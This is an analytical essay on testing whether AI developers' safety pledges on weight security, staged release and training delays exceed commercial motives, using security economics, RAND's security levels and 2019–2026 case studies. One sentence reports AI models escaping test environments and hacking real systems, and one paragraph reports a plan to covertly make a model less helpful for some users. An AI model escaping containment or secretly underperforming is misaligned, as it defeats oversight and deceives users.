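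The commercial motive to prevent theft is weaker when the thief isn't a competitor, because the developer internalises a much smaller share of the harm. Suppose a hostile state steals a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack other countries' power grids. Unless the state gives the weights to its own companies, the developer may lose no customers, and nobody may ever find out about the theft. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the similar example of an adversary that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

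Mitch and colleagues doubt that the market will provide enough security against the most capable states, partly because of the same competitive pressure that can erode testing. They also set out the opposing argument. Some people think the market will provide enough security because leading developers have money, expertise and a reputation to protect.

### How much security a firm would buy for itself

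Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect information if it cares only about its own losses. In their model, an attack comes with probability t. It succeeds with probability v if the firm adds nothing to its existing security, and then costs the firm λ. The expected loss is therefore D = vtλ. Spending z on extra security lowers the probability of success from v to S, so the firm's net benefit is

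(v − S)tλ − z

As in the earlier one-firm illustration, the firm stops when another dollar of security saves it only a dollar, and how soon that happens depends on how S falls as z rises. Gordon and Loeb studied two formulas, in which α and β measure how well spending works:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β  or  S = v^(αz + 1)

For both formulas, they proved that the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For S = v^(αz + 1), setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives z/D = ln(x)/x, where x = −αD ln(v). The maximum of ln(x)/x is 1/e, at x = e.

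Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion if its weights were stolen, and the chance of that happening this year is 5%. The expected private loss is $500 million, so the ceiling on new security spending is about $184 million. That ceiling would be the same even if the theft also cost the rest of the world a trillion dollars.

The best amount to spend is often well below the ceiling. With the first formula and β = 1, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, or $125 million here. At the value of α where the developer spends the full $125 million, the chance of theft falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the developer also had to pay for harm to others, making its loss a hundred times larger, it would spend about $2.4 billion and cut the chance to 0.25%.

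The ceiling can show that a pledge exceeds the commercial baseline, but not that it falls short of it. If the developer in this example promised $300 million of new security, the pledge would exceed the baseline, but the ceiling wouldn't show whether a $100 million pledge added anything. Existing security doesn't count towards either figure because the model covers only additional spending.

The 37% figure also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can buy security in small amounts, but a developer can't buy a tenth of an isolated data centre. A fixed cost of $100 million would raise the ceiling in the example by $100 million. Other formulas for S can push the best amount to spend towards 100% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, and a firm that theft could ruin might pay extra for safety. A more cautious assessor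 could use the whole expected loss, $500 million, as the ceiling, because a firm that is indifferent to risk would never pay more than that, whatever the formula.

The inputs are guesses too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but a leak by someone with permission to use a model is weak evidence of how often hackers would succeed.

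Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may sensibly leave its most exposed information unprotected. If spending z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S = v^(αz + 1), it achieves little when v is close to 1. In one of their numerical examples, the firm spends money only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A developer that expects a top intelligence agency to get in regardless may therefore spend nothing on stopping that agency, even if it spends heavily on stopping criminals.

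### RAND's five security levels

The commercial motive to protect model weights depends heavily on who might steal them, so an assessor needs a security scale based on types of attacker. RAND published one in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal weights. Each level of the scale includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop | Examples of measures |
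|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
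| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The commercial baseline and the pledge can both be placed on this scale. If a developer would reach SL2 unprompted and promises SL3, the pledge adds the measures that SL3 requires beyond SL2. Comparing levels is better than comparing budgets, because strong protection against hackers doesn't make up for weak protection against bribed employees. The scale is least reliable at the top. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures are enough against any attacker to thinking that no defence would do much to stop the strongest states.

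Public cost estimates are scarce. RAND notes that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, and that some of the cost is lost productivity. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres for SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them. For a developer paying $20 billion, such facilities would make commercial sense only if they prevented at least $20 billion of its own expected losses over their lifetime.

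### What developers have promised and done

The 2023 White House commitments included protection against insider threats, which first appears at SL3 on RAND's scale. But the signatories didn't promise to stop any particular attacker, so a company could claim to have kept the commitment with defences much weaker than SL3.

Anthropic has since made a more specific commitment, roughly equivalent to SL3. In a passage of its framework that Stelling and colleagues quote, it promises strong protection against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not against state hackers who devise new attacks for a particular target.

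Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, according to AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety plans. SL4 would apply once AI has largely replaced people in AI research. Nevo objects that the framework asks only for SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's plan for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's plan sounds like SL2 or slightly better.

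The best public evidence of actual practice is one informed person's estimate. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. If that is right, most of these companies would have needed little new work to meet a promise of SL2 and somewhat more to meet a promise of SL3.

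The timing of upgrades is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Mitch and colleagues report that Google strengthened its security after finding that a Gemini model was close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks. Anthropic activated its higher protections in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that a new Claude model would help people develop biological weapons. Both companies gave danger as their reason. But more dangerous models are usually more valuable, so a firm that cared only about theft might have tightened its security at about the same time.

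Almost every leading AI developer has signed some pledge, but an assessor can also compare them with companies outside AI. Chip designers, drug companies and banks hold valuable secrets and have made no AI pledge. RAND's experts generally understood that many organisations outside frontier AI already had many of the measures in place, especially at the lower levels, so SL1 and most of SL2 are common practice. At the higher levels, the comparison would need data on which attackers these companies can stop, and they keep that data as confidential as AI developers do.

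### Two readings of the 17% score

Wang and colleagues gave the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments an average of 17% for weight security, the lowest average for any commitment. (The results section of their paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.) They checked public documents for cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each had two of the three, and no company had all three. Only Anthropic reported an insider threat programme.

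Security may have been weak, in which case most of the signatories had not kept this part of the pledge, and a new pledge with real enforcement could add a lot. Or the companies may have had good security and not disclosed it. The commercial baseline might then already be high, and a new pledge might add only disclosure. An assessor who mistakes secrecy for weakness will greatly overestimate what a new pledge would add.

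Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may withhold details for security reasons, and that the signatories never promised to publish this information. But at least one company had disclosed each of the three practices, so a company can say it has an insider programme without helping thieves. Silence on all three is therefore slightly more worrying than silence about technical details.

An outside auditor could settle the question. Brundage and colleagues include information security in the audits they propose. The auditor could usefully report that a skilled team, starting with an ordinary employee's access, spent two months trying to copy the weights and failed. The public would then know roughly which attackers the company can stop, without learning how it stops them.

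Some of the zeros have a simpler explanation. Meta and Stability AI scored zero, but both had published the weights of leading models, and RAND points out that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. Other signatories largely didn't develop models. Without Meta, the members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 53% on weight security, which is still low but much higher than 17%.

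Firms that publish their weights don't belong in the peer group for this measure. Counting them would make guarding weights look unusual, so an ordinary precaution by a firm that sells access to a secret model would look additional. The exclusion should apply to individual models rather than whole companies, because a developer can publish a small model and keep its best one secret. Even a model planned for release needs some protection until then, though its theft a week early would harm the developer much less than the theft of a model it meant to keep secret.

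### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. US officials have accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to American models.

Securing a model's weights doesn't stop distillation, because the copier uses the same access that paying customers have. Developers need other defenses, such as limiting how many questions each account can ask, checking who customers are, and looking for suspicious use. RAND lists distillation as a separate route to a model's capabilities. Securing the weights doesn't protect research methods either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that people can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

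The accusations give developers a stronger commercial reason to guard their outputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, warns that this kind of copying threatens the business of selling access to models. Developers bear much of that loss themselves, so most defences against distillation belong in the commercial baseline, and a pledge to limit suspicious accounts would probably add little to it.

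The effect on weight security could go either way. If the accusations are right, some competitors are very keen to copy American models, and they might try theft if developers blocked distillation. But the easier distillation is, the less a competitor gains from also stealing the weights. If competitors in the earlier example could capture 60% of the value of the developer's lead through distillation, theft would cost the developer a further $4 billion instead of $10 billion. With the same 5% chance of theft, the expected loss would fall to $200 million and the 37% ceiling to about $74 million.

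The danger to everyone else might not fall as much, since a thief gets the original model and can remove its safeguards. An assessor therefore shouldn't raise the commercial baseline for weight security just because developers complain about copying. A bigger security budget would be better evidence, if the new money went to protecting weights rather than screening customers.

### A verdict for each level

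These verdicts apply to a developer that sells access to a leading model and keeps its weights secret. They rest on judgement because no developer has published how much each security level costs or saves it.

| Level | Does it pay for itself? | Practice in 2025 | What a pledge would add | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Yes | Ordinary in most industries | Nothing | High |
| SL2 | Yes | Most frontier developers, with some behind | Nothing at most, something at the laggards | Medium to high |
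| SL3 | Probably, if the model earns enough | Most were on the way | Mainly earlier adoption | Low to medium |
| SL4 | Only in part | A few may have started | Probably a lot | Medium |
| SL5 | Not at present | Nobody | Nearly everything, if the developer could do it | High |

SL3 is the hardest to judge. Attackers at this level include industrial spies and disloyal employees, who might take a model to a competitor, so the developer would bear much of the loss. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. A developer with large revenues would probably reach SL3 eventually without a pledge, so a pledge should get credit only for getting it there sooner.

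RAND's list of SL4 measures includes compliance with the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. A developer that needs this approval to sell to federal agencies would comply for the revenue, so the pledge gets no credit for it. Other SL4 measures, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system, mostly protect the weights and are inconvenient for researchers. Adopting these is better evidence that a pledge has changed the developer's behavior.

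Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also think that commercial motives are not enough to bring companies to the top of the scale. Drawing on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, they call for public investment in security that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from such investment.

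A company could not credibly promise to reach SL5 on its own. RAND judged in 2024 that the level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the project, but that doesn't commit either company to the standard.

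A company could credibly promise to prepare for SL5. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. To do that, developers would have to start now on buildings and specialised chips that take years to plan. A promise to have one suitable building ready by a fixed date would be easy to check, and few companies would spend the money early for commercial reasons alone.

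However, the commercial baseline may rise. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI automates more AI research, a leading model will earn its developer more through that research than through sales. Theft would then cost the developer more, and the developer would lose fewer sales by cutting the model off from the internet. If that happens, developers could have commercial reasons to adopt some of the SL4 and SL5 measures that would count today as exceeding commercial motives.

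## Applying the tests to staged release and delay

Staged release is the hardest of the three measures to judge from outside, because a cautious developer and one that is short of chips both give access to a few selected customers and make the rest wait. No law requires developers to release models in stages, and the Seoul signatories did not promise to. The cases below therefore mostly show what developers do without a law or pledge, which is the baseline for judging any future pledge.

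### Commercial reasons to release in steps

| Reason | How it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing capacity | The developer can't serve everyone, so it chooses whom to serve | Chips stand idle while it turns customers away |
| Early feedback | A small group finds faults cheaply | The group stays small long after the developer has fixed the faults |
| Premium pricing | Keen buyers pay a high price before a cheaper version appears | The first users pay little or nothing |
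| Publicity | A model that few people can use attracts attention | The developer keeps quiet about the restriction |
| Fear of a damaging incident | A scandal would cost the developer customers | The harm would fall on strangers who couldn't trace it |
| Protection from copying | Fewer accounts give rivals fewer chances to distil the model | Rivals are among the first users |

Refusing paying customers while chips sit idle is good evidence of restraint, because the developer loses money immediately. Suppose a developer turns away customers who would pay $200 million a month for its new model. If the chips that would have served them sit idle, it gives up nearly all of that money. If those chips serve an older model and earn $180 million a month, it gives up only $20 million a month, which the publicity alone might repay. An assessor therefore needs records of how heavily the developer used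 its chips, as well as the list of customers it refused.

A release condition tied to a safety result is also hard to explain by commercial motives. A developer that is only waiting for chips has no reason to promise to open a model once testers need more than 200 hours to break its safeguards. If the chips arrive first and the model stays closed, the developer was probably waiting for the test result.

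The proposal *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes waits that last a fixed number of days from waits that end when the developer meets a condition. A fixed wait is easier to check, but it reveals less about the developer's motive, because any number of days might happen to suit the business.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version and withheld the largest, saying people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

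Several commercial explanations don't fit this case. Users would have run GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI's computing capacity didn't matter, and OpenAI wasn't selling access to the model. Publicity does fit, as critics said at the time, because OpenAI needed money and staff, and a model described as too dangerous to publish made headlines around the world.

Restricting GPT-2 departed from common practice. Researchers then normally published their language models in full, as Google had done with BERT a few months earlier. The restriction probably went beyond what a purely commercial lab would have done, but the sacrifice was so small that a little publicity could have made up for it. The protection was also short-lived, because in August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model.

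### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Much more money was at stake when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports 12 founding organisations and about 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's stated reason, which Willison (2026) summarised the same day, was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

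A shortage of chips is the most credible rival explanation. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand and might lack the computing power to share Mythos more widely. Some users also suspected that the company had weakened its existing models to free chips for Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic said it had lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, but denied that the change was related to Mythos or a lack of computing power.

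Premium pricing explains the restriction less well. Partners' listed price was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $125 per million received, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for the public version. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic was funding the partners' access, so it probably didn't restrict the model in order to charge more. The article also reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model. The restriction therefore clearly departed from the company's usual practice, although a shortage of chips could also have caused it.

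Anthropic had also made wider access conditional on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards added. Fable redirects risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company was releasing Fable because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

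The condition would be better evidence if Anthropic had said in April what "sufficient" meant. Without a number fixed in advance, an assessor can't tell whether the safeguards met the standard or the company lowered it when it wanted to sell. Nolan points out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing. A new flagship at twice the price of Opus 4.8 was useful to a company about to approach investors. But the company had also built and tested new safeguards in those nine weeks, so safety and commercial motives may both have played a part.

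Fable's safeguards need to be judged separately. The block on distillation belongs in the commercial baseline, like other defences against copying. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes a safeguard against using Fable to build rival frontier models, which also mostly belongs there. Anthropic first planned to make Fable secretly less helpful with such work, about 0.03% of Fable's traffic. It justified this by the danger of speeding up less careful developers. After objections, it switched to openly handing these requests to Opus 4.8.

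The blocks on hacking and biology are different because they also turn away legitimate security researchers and scientists. Penn told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to block fewer harmless requests over time. The sacrifice was modest, since at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. A firm worried only about its reputation might have chosen something similar. OpenAI was already giving only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, so this kind of restriction looked less unusual by June than GPT-2's did in 2019.

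Stratechery says the cautious introduction of Mythos may well have been justified, but finds it suspicious that Anthropic's safety policies so often suit its business. With Fable, the company began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said this was to protect against jailbreaks and that it would not train on the data, which would be very valuable for training. The policy also hurt Anthropic commercially, and Mowshowitz mentions it among the company's difficulties in the third quarter. If customers left because of it, the case for a purely commercial motive is weaker, at least in the short run.

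Shortly after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that they stayed off the market for twenty days. An assessor has to leave those days out of any measure of Anthropic's restraint, because the company had no lawful alternative.

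### Gemini 4 Carbon in October

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows how little restricted access alone tells an outsider about a company's motives. On 28 October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, that the model had taken first place in its overall ranking while open only to selected users. Google thus had the publicity of the top model without having to serve it to everyone, which would suit either a company short of chips or one that wanted a few weeks of careful testing.

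Three weeks later Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth in seven weeks. When a company releases models that quickly, restricting one for a few weeks loses it fewer sales than it would have in 2023, because customers soon have something else to buy. To credit Google with restraint, an assessor would need evidence that Carbon had to achieve a safety result before general release, or that Google refused customers while it had chips to spare.

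### Anthropic's delays in November

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 30 November a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out what Anthropic had done on its own. Three of the measures involve waiting:

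- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. No incident had prompted the delay. He added that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

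The pause on releases looks most like restraint. Anthropic ties the end of the pause to a safety result and says its classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It has held back finished models that it could presumably sell. Fear of a damaging incident could still explain part of the decision, especially after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. To test Anthropic's claim, an assessor would need the standard and the classifiers' scores before and after the pause.

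Outsiders can say less about the training delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, which would make the gap part of the normal cycle. Another noticed that the six weeks end around when the new Congress takes its seats. A third replied that the delay was only one of several costly steps, including moving researchers to safety work.

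The staff transfers are probably better evidence than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If the delay were only a pause between training runs, the company would have no reason to reassign those people indefinitely. An assessor could check in six months whether they were still in their new roles.

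Amodei describes a business benefit from safety. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes respond in the same way. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, some of what looks like sacrifice helps Anthropic hire, and part of the delay belongs in its commercial baseline. The company especially needed goodwill in November, because several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

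In October, before the decision became public, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read it as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. On that reading, a unilateral training delay a month later was more than the company had led investors to expect. But a prospectus is written for its own purposes and may not fully reflect a company's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, holds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision by pressures outsiders can't see.

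Anthropic had already put off the November start when it told the public, so the public promise can't have caused that decision, though it may make the company less willing to cut the delay short. The 14-day wait is a promise about future conduct, but its wording doesn't settle which models advance the frontier or when training ends. The end of training is hard to define because a developer can take usable versions of a model from the middle of a training run. If Anthropic would normally have spent ten days testing a new model before letting its researchers use it, the promise adds only four days.

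### What six weeks might cost

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.29 billion a week. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of revenue to model versions released in the previous six months. At 80%, recent models would bring in about $1.03 billion a week, or about $6.2 billion over six weeks.

That figure is an upper bound at current sales, because it assumes that customers who can't get a newer model buy nothing. But the training delay leaves Anthropic's existing models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and most customers would presumably keep using them. If a tenth of the recent-model sales depended on having the newer model, the loss would be about $0.6 billion.

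The figure of one tenth is a guess, but Anthropic has data that could replace it. For twenty days in June, its customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept its other models. Suppose, using invented figures, that daily sales of those two had been $50 million, and that daily sales of the other models rose by $45 million after customers lost them. Then a tenth of the $50 million depended on the newest models. The estimate would be rough because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on sale only briefly.

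Both estimates fit the pause on general releases better than the training delay. Anthropic loses sales every week it keeps a finished model off the market. Delaying training postpones sales that were still months away, and the company loses them for good only if rivals take the customers in the meantime.

| Assumption | Cost of six weeks |
|---|---|
| All sales of recent models disappear | $6.2 billion |
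| A tenth of them disappears | $0.6 billion |
| The next model sells just as well, six weeks later | $0.3 billion |

The last row assumes that the model would bring in $27 billion over 26 weeks and that the company could earn 10% a year on the money if it came on time. All three rows are based on revenue, and profit would fall by less because Anthropic would also save the cost of serving those customers. The chips reserved for pretraining could also serve other customers, which would lower the cost further. But revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and if it keeps growing like that, six weeks of sales next summer will be worth much more than six weeks of sales now.

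Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, that is over $70 billion, more than ten times the upper bound on lost sales. But the delay may not have caused the rise. The shares had fallen below their offer price only the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, so large movements were normal, and the essay contained much else that investors might have liked. The rise is a reason to doubt that the delay was a costly signal of sincerity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic expected to profit from the delay.

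With these costs in view, the verdicts are as follows. They are judgements from public evidence, and internal records could overturn most of them.

| Case | Most plausible commercial motive | Beyond the commercial baseline? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Publicity | Probably, at very little cost | Medium |
| Mythos Preview | Shortage of chips | Probably in part | Low to medium |
| Fable 5: blocks on distillation and building rival models | Protection from competitors | Mostly not | Medium to high |
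| Fable 5: blocks on hacking and biology | Fear of an incident | Somewhat | Low to medium |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Publicity or a shortage of chips | Impossible to judge without Google's records | None |
| Pause on general releases | Fear of an incident | Probably | Medium |
| Training delay | A normal gap between training runs | Probably, mainly because of the staff transfers | Low to medium |
| 14-day wait | Ordinary testing | Only the days beyond normal testing | Low |

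### What the delays achieve

A delay can cost a developer a great deal and still barely postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the November measures. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

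The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because the best AI model they can already use is only slightly behind the new one. These results all come from one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

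Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the delay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Even if he is right that the effect is too small, the delay may still exceed what commercial motives would produce, because a purely commercial firm might not have slowed down at all.

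The forecasters' estimate of two to three days of delay also leaves out part of what Anthropic says it wanted, which was time to improve security and alignment. A six-week delay that took the company's defences from stopping criminals to stopping most state hackers would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. But if Anthropic starts training in January with the same defences it had in November, those few days may be most of what the delay achieved.

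## Combining the results and checking them against later conduct

The investment test and the common-practice test can conflict. The table lists a proposed verdict for each combination of results, assuming the assessor has already excluded whatever the law requires.

| Does the measure pay for itself? | Do comparable firms already take it? | Verdict | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Probably not additional | Whether competition is eroding the practice |
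| No | No | Probably additional | Whether the firm left out a benefit |
| Yes | No | Unclear | Ignorance, a barrier or an overstated benefit |
| No | Yes | Unclear | Earlier pledges, expected laws or a hidden benefit |

### When the tests disagree

Suppose outside testing costs $1 million per model and saves a developer $3 million, yet only one of ten comparable firms does it. Managers at the other nine may not know about the saving. A pledge could then be additional even though the measure is profitable, because it prompts those managers to investigate the measure. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how industry codes can spread profitable methods through workshops and written guidance. The pledge deserves credit only for the period before the managers would have learned of the saving anyway.

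A barrier, such as a shortage of qualified testers, could also explain why the practice is rare. The pledge gets credit if it helps remove the barrier, for example by paying for a shared testing team. Cames and colleagues wanted to abolish the barrier argument in carbon markets, so an assessor should at least ask for proof, dated before the pledge, that the firm tried and failed to hire testers.

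If there is no sign that ignorance or a barrier led the nine firms to pass up the apparent saving, the assessor has probably overstated the benefit and has good reason to recheck the calculation. Here the true saving would have to be less than a third of the estimate.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million, returns $1 million, and seven of ten firms already have it. Those firms may have adopted it because of earlier pledges, which would make them a poor guide to what commercial motives alone produce. Or they may expect a law to require it soon, in which case a new pledge would only make adoption happen sooner. Company documents sometimes help distinguish legally required measures from voluntary ones. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

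The safeguard may also benefit the firm in ways its accounts don't show. King and Lenox suggest that membership of an industry code works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident the firm can argue that it followed accepted practice. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts. Each firm then gains from the whole industry's better reputation. As with goodwill, these benefits count in the investment test only if the firm would get them without signing.

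### How errors accumulate

Suppose 30 of every 100 pledged measures are additional, and an assessor's procedure passes 80% of those 30 and 30% of the other 70. That makes 24 correct passes and 21 wrong ones, so only 53% of passes are correct. Fail results are more reliable, since 49 of the 55 measures that fail would have happened anyway.

The result depends heavily on how many pledges are additional to begin with. If only 10% are, about 23% of the pledges that pass the same procedure will be additional, and if half are, about 73% will be. Downs and colleagues argue that pledges without enforcement are mostly shallow, which suggests starting with a low estimate. Carbon markets had similar trouble with false passes, since more than half of the credits for Indian wind farms very probably weren't additional.

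Requiring a measure to pass both tests helps if the tests give wrong results in different cases. If each test has the error rates above and their errors are independent, about 19 of the 30 additional measures and 6 of the others pass both, so 75% of passes are correct. The assessor misses the other 11 additional measures. But the errors may have a common cause. If a firm hides its customers' demand for a safeguard, the safeguard looks unprofitable, and if rivals don't disclose that they use it too, it also looks rare. If both tests were always wrong about the same measures, only 53% of passes would be correct, the same as with one test.

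Subtracting the commercial baseline from a pledged quantity also magnifies the percentage error. Suppose a firm promises 50 expert-days of red-teaming and the assessor puts the commercial baseline at 40, give or take 5. The pledge then adds 10 days, give or take 5, so an error of about 12% in the baseline produces an error of 50% in the result.

### Who should worry about which error

A treaty partner should worry most about wrong passes, because it gives something up in exchange for the measure. Suppose Southland gives up something it values at 60 for a safety measure in Northland that it values at 100. Southland gains nothing in return if Northland would have taken the measure anyway. On average, Southland loses 7 if 53% of passes are correct and gains 15 if 75% are. It should insist on both tests, even though it will turn down some good offers.

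Which error is worse for a regulator depends on the decision it faces. If it is considering accepting a pledge instead of passing a law, the worse error is wrongly concluding that the pledge is additional, meaning that it exceeds what commercial motives would produce. The public would then lose the law and get nothing in return. But a regulator may also leave a practice to the market because it has judged the pledge "not additional". If that judgment is wrong, the practice may disappear when the pledge lapses, with no law to replace it.

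A company that has made a real sacrifice loses if it wrongly fails the tests. It also loses when other companies wrongly pass, because the public then can't tell it from companies that gave up nothing. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Companies with empty pledges gain from this confusion, so companies will disagree about how strict the tests should be.

### What conduct can add

An assessor can improve on these odds by watching what firms do later. If a firm drops a measure when its rivals advance, commercial motives alone were not enough to sustain it, at least at the time. If the firm keeps the measure after a pledge lapses and no law requires it, commercial motives probably were enough, though the staff's conscience could also explain it.

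A measure that passed the tests in the example has a 53% chance of being additional. Suppose that when a rival pulls ahead, firms drop 40% of additional measures and 10% of commercially useful ones. If the firm keeps this measure, the chance that it was additional falls only to 43%, because firms keep most measures of both kinds. If the firm drops it, the chance rises to 82%, so the best evidence that a measure was additional tends to arrive after the firm has dropped it.

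A firm may also drop a measure for innocent reasons. A law may now require it, a cheaper method may do the same job, or the danger may have turned out smaller than expected. Most of the documented retreats are changes to what companies promise, and a company's actual safeguards may be stronger or weaker than its promises.

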